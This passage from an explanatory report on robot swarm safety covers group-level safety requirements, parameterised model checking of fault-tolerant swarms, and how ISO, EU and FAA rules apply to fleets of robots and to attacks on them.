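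The patrol needs group requirements of this kind, but some would be hard to test. One is that high-speed collisions must rise by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the swarm cannot communicate. If the swarm normally had one such collision a day, the limit would be less than one extra collision in 1,000 days, while chance alone would typically change the total by about 30. The limit on stationary robots also conflicts with the emergency shutdown, which makes every robot stand still. The operator would have to suspend that limit during a shutdown and set another for where the robots may stop.

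The evidence is also limited. One safety expert reviewed the requirements, and Abeywickrama and colleagues checked nearly all of them in a simulated arena 4 metres square, although the cloakroom is meant for events with 50 to 10,000 guests. They have not yet published a worked example of the whole process.

None of the sample requirements covers deliberate attack. The list of faults includes a robot that cannot communicate, but not one that sends false messages. Engineers could fill this gap without changing the six stages by adding requirements for operation under attack, each with an adversary budget.

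### Proofs for teams of any size

Luckcuck and colleagues argue that testing and simulation alone do not give enough evidence to certify autonomous robots. One reason is that tests of ten robots give little evidence about how eleven will behave. Model checking also becomes harder as robots are added, because the number of joint states grows so quickly. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), an ordinary model checker could not even build a model of 90 robots within an hour.

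The same study answered the question for every team size by checking only two robots, which took less than a tenth of a second. This works when the robots are identical and any way a larger team could break the rule is also possible in a small team. The team size that is enough to check is called the cutoff.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* extends the idea to teams with faulty members. An engineer describes a normal robot and a faulty one. The faulty robot can do everything the normal one does but may also go wrong at any step, for example by getting stuck in one direction or misjudging whether it is in contact with the others. The engineer then chooses a number λ and asks whether a rule holds for every team size n when n/λ of the robots, rounded down, are faulty.

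The alpha algorithm was checked against the requirement that every working robot must keep regaining contact with the swarm. It met the requirement with one robot in four faulty but not with one in three, because the swarm could then split and never regroup. By this result, a swarm of ten can tolerate two faulty robots.

The checker tries faults at every possible moment, so the result also covers an adversary who chooses the worst timing, as long as the compromised robots do only what the listed faults allow. The result does not cover a robot that rams a teammate or invents messages.

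The rule is weak because it sets no time limit. A robot could lose contact for an hour each time and still satisfy it. The model is also much simpler than a warehouse. The robots move on a grid of five by five squares, turn only by 90 or 180 degrees, and reappear on the opposite side when they drive off an edge. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) argues that some swarm properties require a model of continuous movement as well as discrete steps. For instance, a grid cannot show whether a robot brakes in time. But more detailed models are harder to check. The same paper cites work with models close to the robots' real programs, where probabilistic checks were feasible only for fewer than four robots.

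*Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, a follow-up by Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano, presents a method for calculating the share of faulty agents at which a rule first fails. The share was 33% for trains that share a tunnel and for the alpha algorithm, and 50% for robots that carry an object together.

For teams of any size, the method finds these threshold percentages only to within a margin of 1/d, where the user chooses d. For simplicity, Kouvaros and colleagues set d equal to the cutoff, which was four for the alpha algorithm, so the margin is 25 percentage points. Their theorem then guarantees the rule in every team only when the faulty share is below about 8%. For the trains and the carrying robots, the margin is as large as the threshold itself, so the theorem guarantees nothing for larger teams. A higher d would narrow the margin, but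 the program would have to check larger teams, and checking the alpha algorithm already took over 16 minutes. The earlier result for one robot in four does not depend on this margin.

*Counter Attack on Byzantine Generals* (2012) deals with proofs about message-passing algorithms in which faulty processes can lie. It covers any number of processes, n, of which up to t are faulty, provided n is greater than 3t. In these algorithms, a process typically accepts a message once more than t others have sent it. Because the processes do not move, a proof of this kind would not show that a lying robot stays out of the aisle.

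Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017), in *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, studied robots that move between a finite number of places arranged in a circle. They proved that if each robot moves at its own pace, no program can decide for every algorithm whether the robots are safe on circles of every size. A program can decide this if all the robots move in step. Real robots rarely do, so an engineer may have to choose between a realistic model and one for which a program can decide safety.

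A proof also depends on how well its model matches the robots. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), which takes its requirements from AERoS, criticises earlier models of both the robots and the swarm because they did not use data from actual simulations. For the patrol, an engineer might prove that the robots' rules for swapping posts never leave a gate with too few robots, then test how often real robots behave differently from the model.

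### What the current rules cover

No rule discussed here makes the fleet its main unit, although some come close.

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots, which mostly means robot arms. It is relevant to a team if the robots carry arms or work beside them. ISO (2025) published the current edition in February 2025. Part 1 applies to the robot as the manufacturer supplies it. Part 2 applies to the installation, including how a company integrates, operates and maintains it, but does not apply to airborne robots. The standard addresses attacks only partly. According to The Robot Report, Part 1 now has cybersecurity requirements where they affect robot safety, and Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the new edition of Part 2 also adds some.

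The published edition of ISO 3691-4, from 2023, covers driverless industrial trucks, including many warehouse robots. ANSI's *ISO 3691-4:2023 Driverless Industrial Trucks* explains that the standard applies to trucks and their systems, and that the control system can be separate from the truck. The standard could therefore cover a central planner, which brings it closer to covering a fleet. It also has requirements for preparing the area where the trucks drive, but it does not cover dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal, for which stopping may be the wrong fallback.

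ISO (2026) has circulated a draft revision, which was open for public comment until 9 September 2026. According to BSI, the British standards body, the draft leaves out several hazards, including those related to protection against corruption, the supervisory function and self-evolving behaviour such as artificial intelligence. Corruption here means accidental or deliberate changes to software and data, so the draft does not address attacks that alter them. The draft also defines a truck as a machine designed to handle loads, so a patrol robot that carries nothing would probably not count as one.

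The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, addresses attack. It entered into force in July 2023, and most of its duties apply from 20 January 2027. Its requirements for the design and construction of machinery include protection against corruption. Where the risks warrant it, control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. *The new machinery regulation is published*, by the European farm machinery association CEMA, describes a new supervisory function for autonomous mobile machines, in which the robot sends information and alerts to a supervisor who can stop and restart it. A manufacturer that followed the draft of ISO 3691-4 would therefore still need other evidence for two of the Regulation's new topics, corruption and supervision.

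The Regulation applies mainly to individual machines, but it also treats an assembly of machines as machinery if they are arranged and controlled to work as a whole. Ten robots under one planner might qualify, but it is less clear whether a swarm without a controller or a fleet bought from several manufacturers would.

Aviation rules often focus on the pilot. In the United States, section 107.35 of the federal aviation regulations forbids one person from flying more than one small drone at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver, as it has for drone shows. A waiver can set conditions for the whole operation, so in practice it can work like a fleet-level requirement, but section 107.35 itself does not address attacks. In August 2025 the agency proposed separate rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight, which would place more responsibility on the operating company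 and include cybersecurity duties.

### Whether teams need rules of their own

Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that existing ISO robot standards make individual robots safe but do not cover the safety of the swarm as a whole. Their claim predates the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 and seems too strong for standards that already cover installations. Still, a standard can cover an installation without requiring anyone to state how many compromised robots the installation must withstand.

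The opposing view is that a good risk assessment of the whole system is enough. In *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, Winfield, Harper and Nembrini argue that swarms should in principle be no harder to validate than other complex systems, and that simple robots make the analysis easier. Their own work supports this, since they discovered anchoring with a standard method, failure mode and effects analysis. The Docklands accident also gives this view some support. The operator already had a wind limit for the whole show, but the crew flew above it, and they would not have learned the wind speed from a new rule about joint states.

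But Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that most of the tools needed to assure a swarm did not yet exist. They analysed faults in individual robots because, they argued, a swarm has no system-wide parts. Their analysis would therefore not cover an adversary who corrupts the software that all the robots share. They also point out that a swarm-level design error can only be an error in the specification of the swarm's behaviour, so an assessor cannot find one until somebody has written that specification.

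This suggests that teams need group-level requirements more than they need separate laws. An assessor could include the five parts in an ordinary risk assessment, and a standard could make them compulsory for any installation whose robots depend on one another. It is harder to decide who must repeat the assessment when the team changes. If the warehouse adds five robots from a second manufacturer, with a different rule for giving way, each manufacturer can show that its own machines comply, but only the operator can test all fifteen together.
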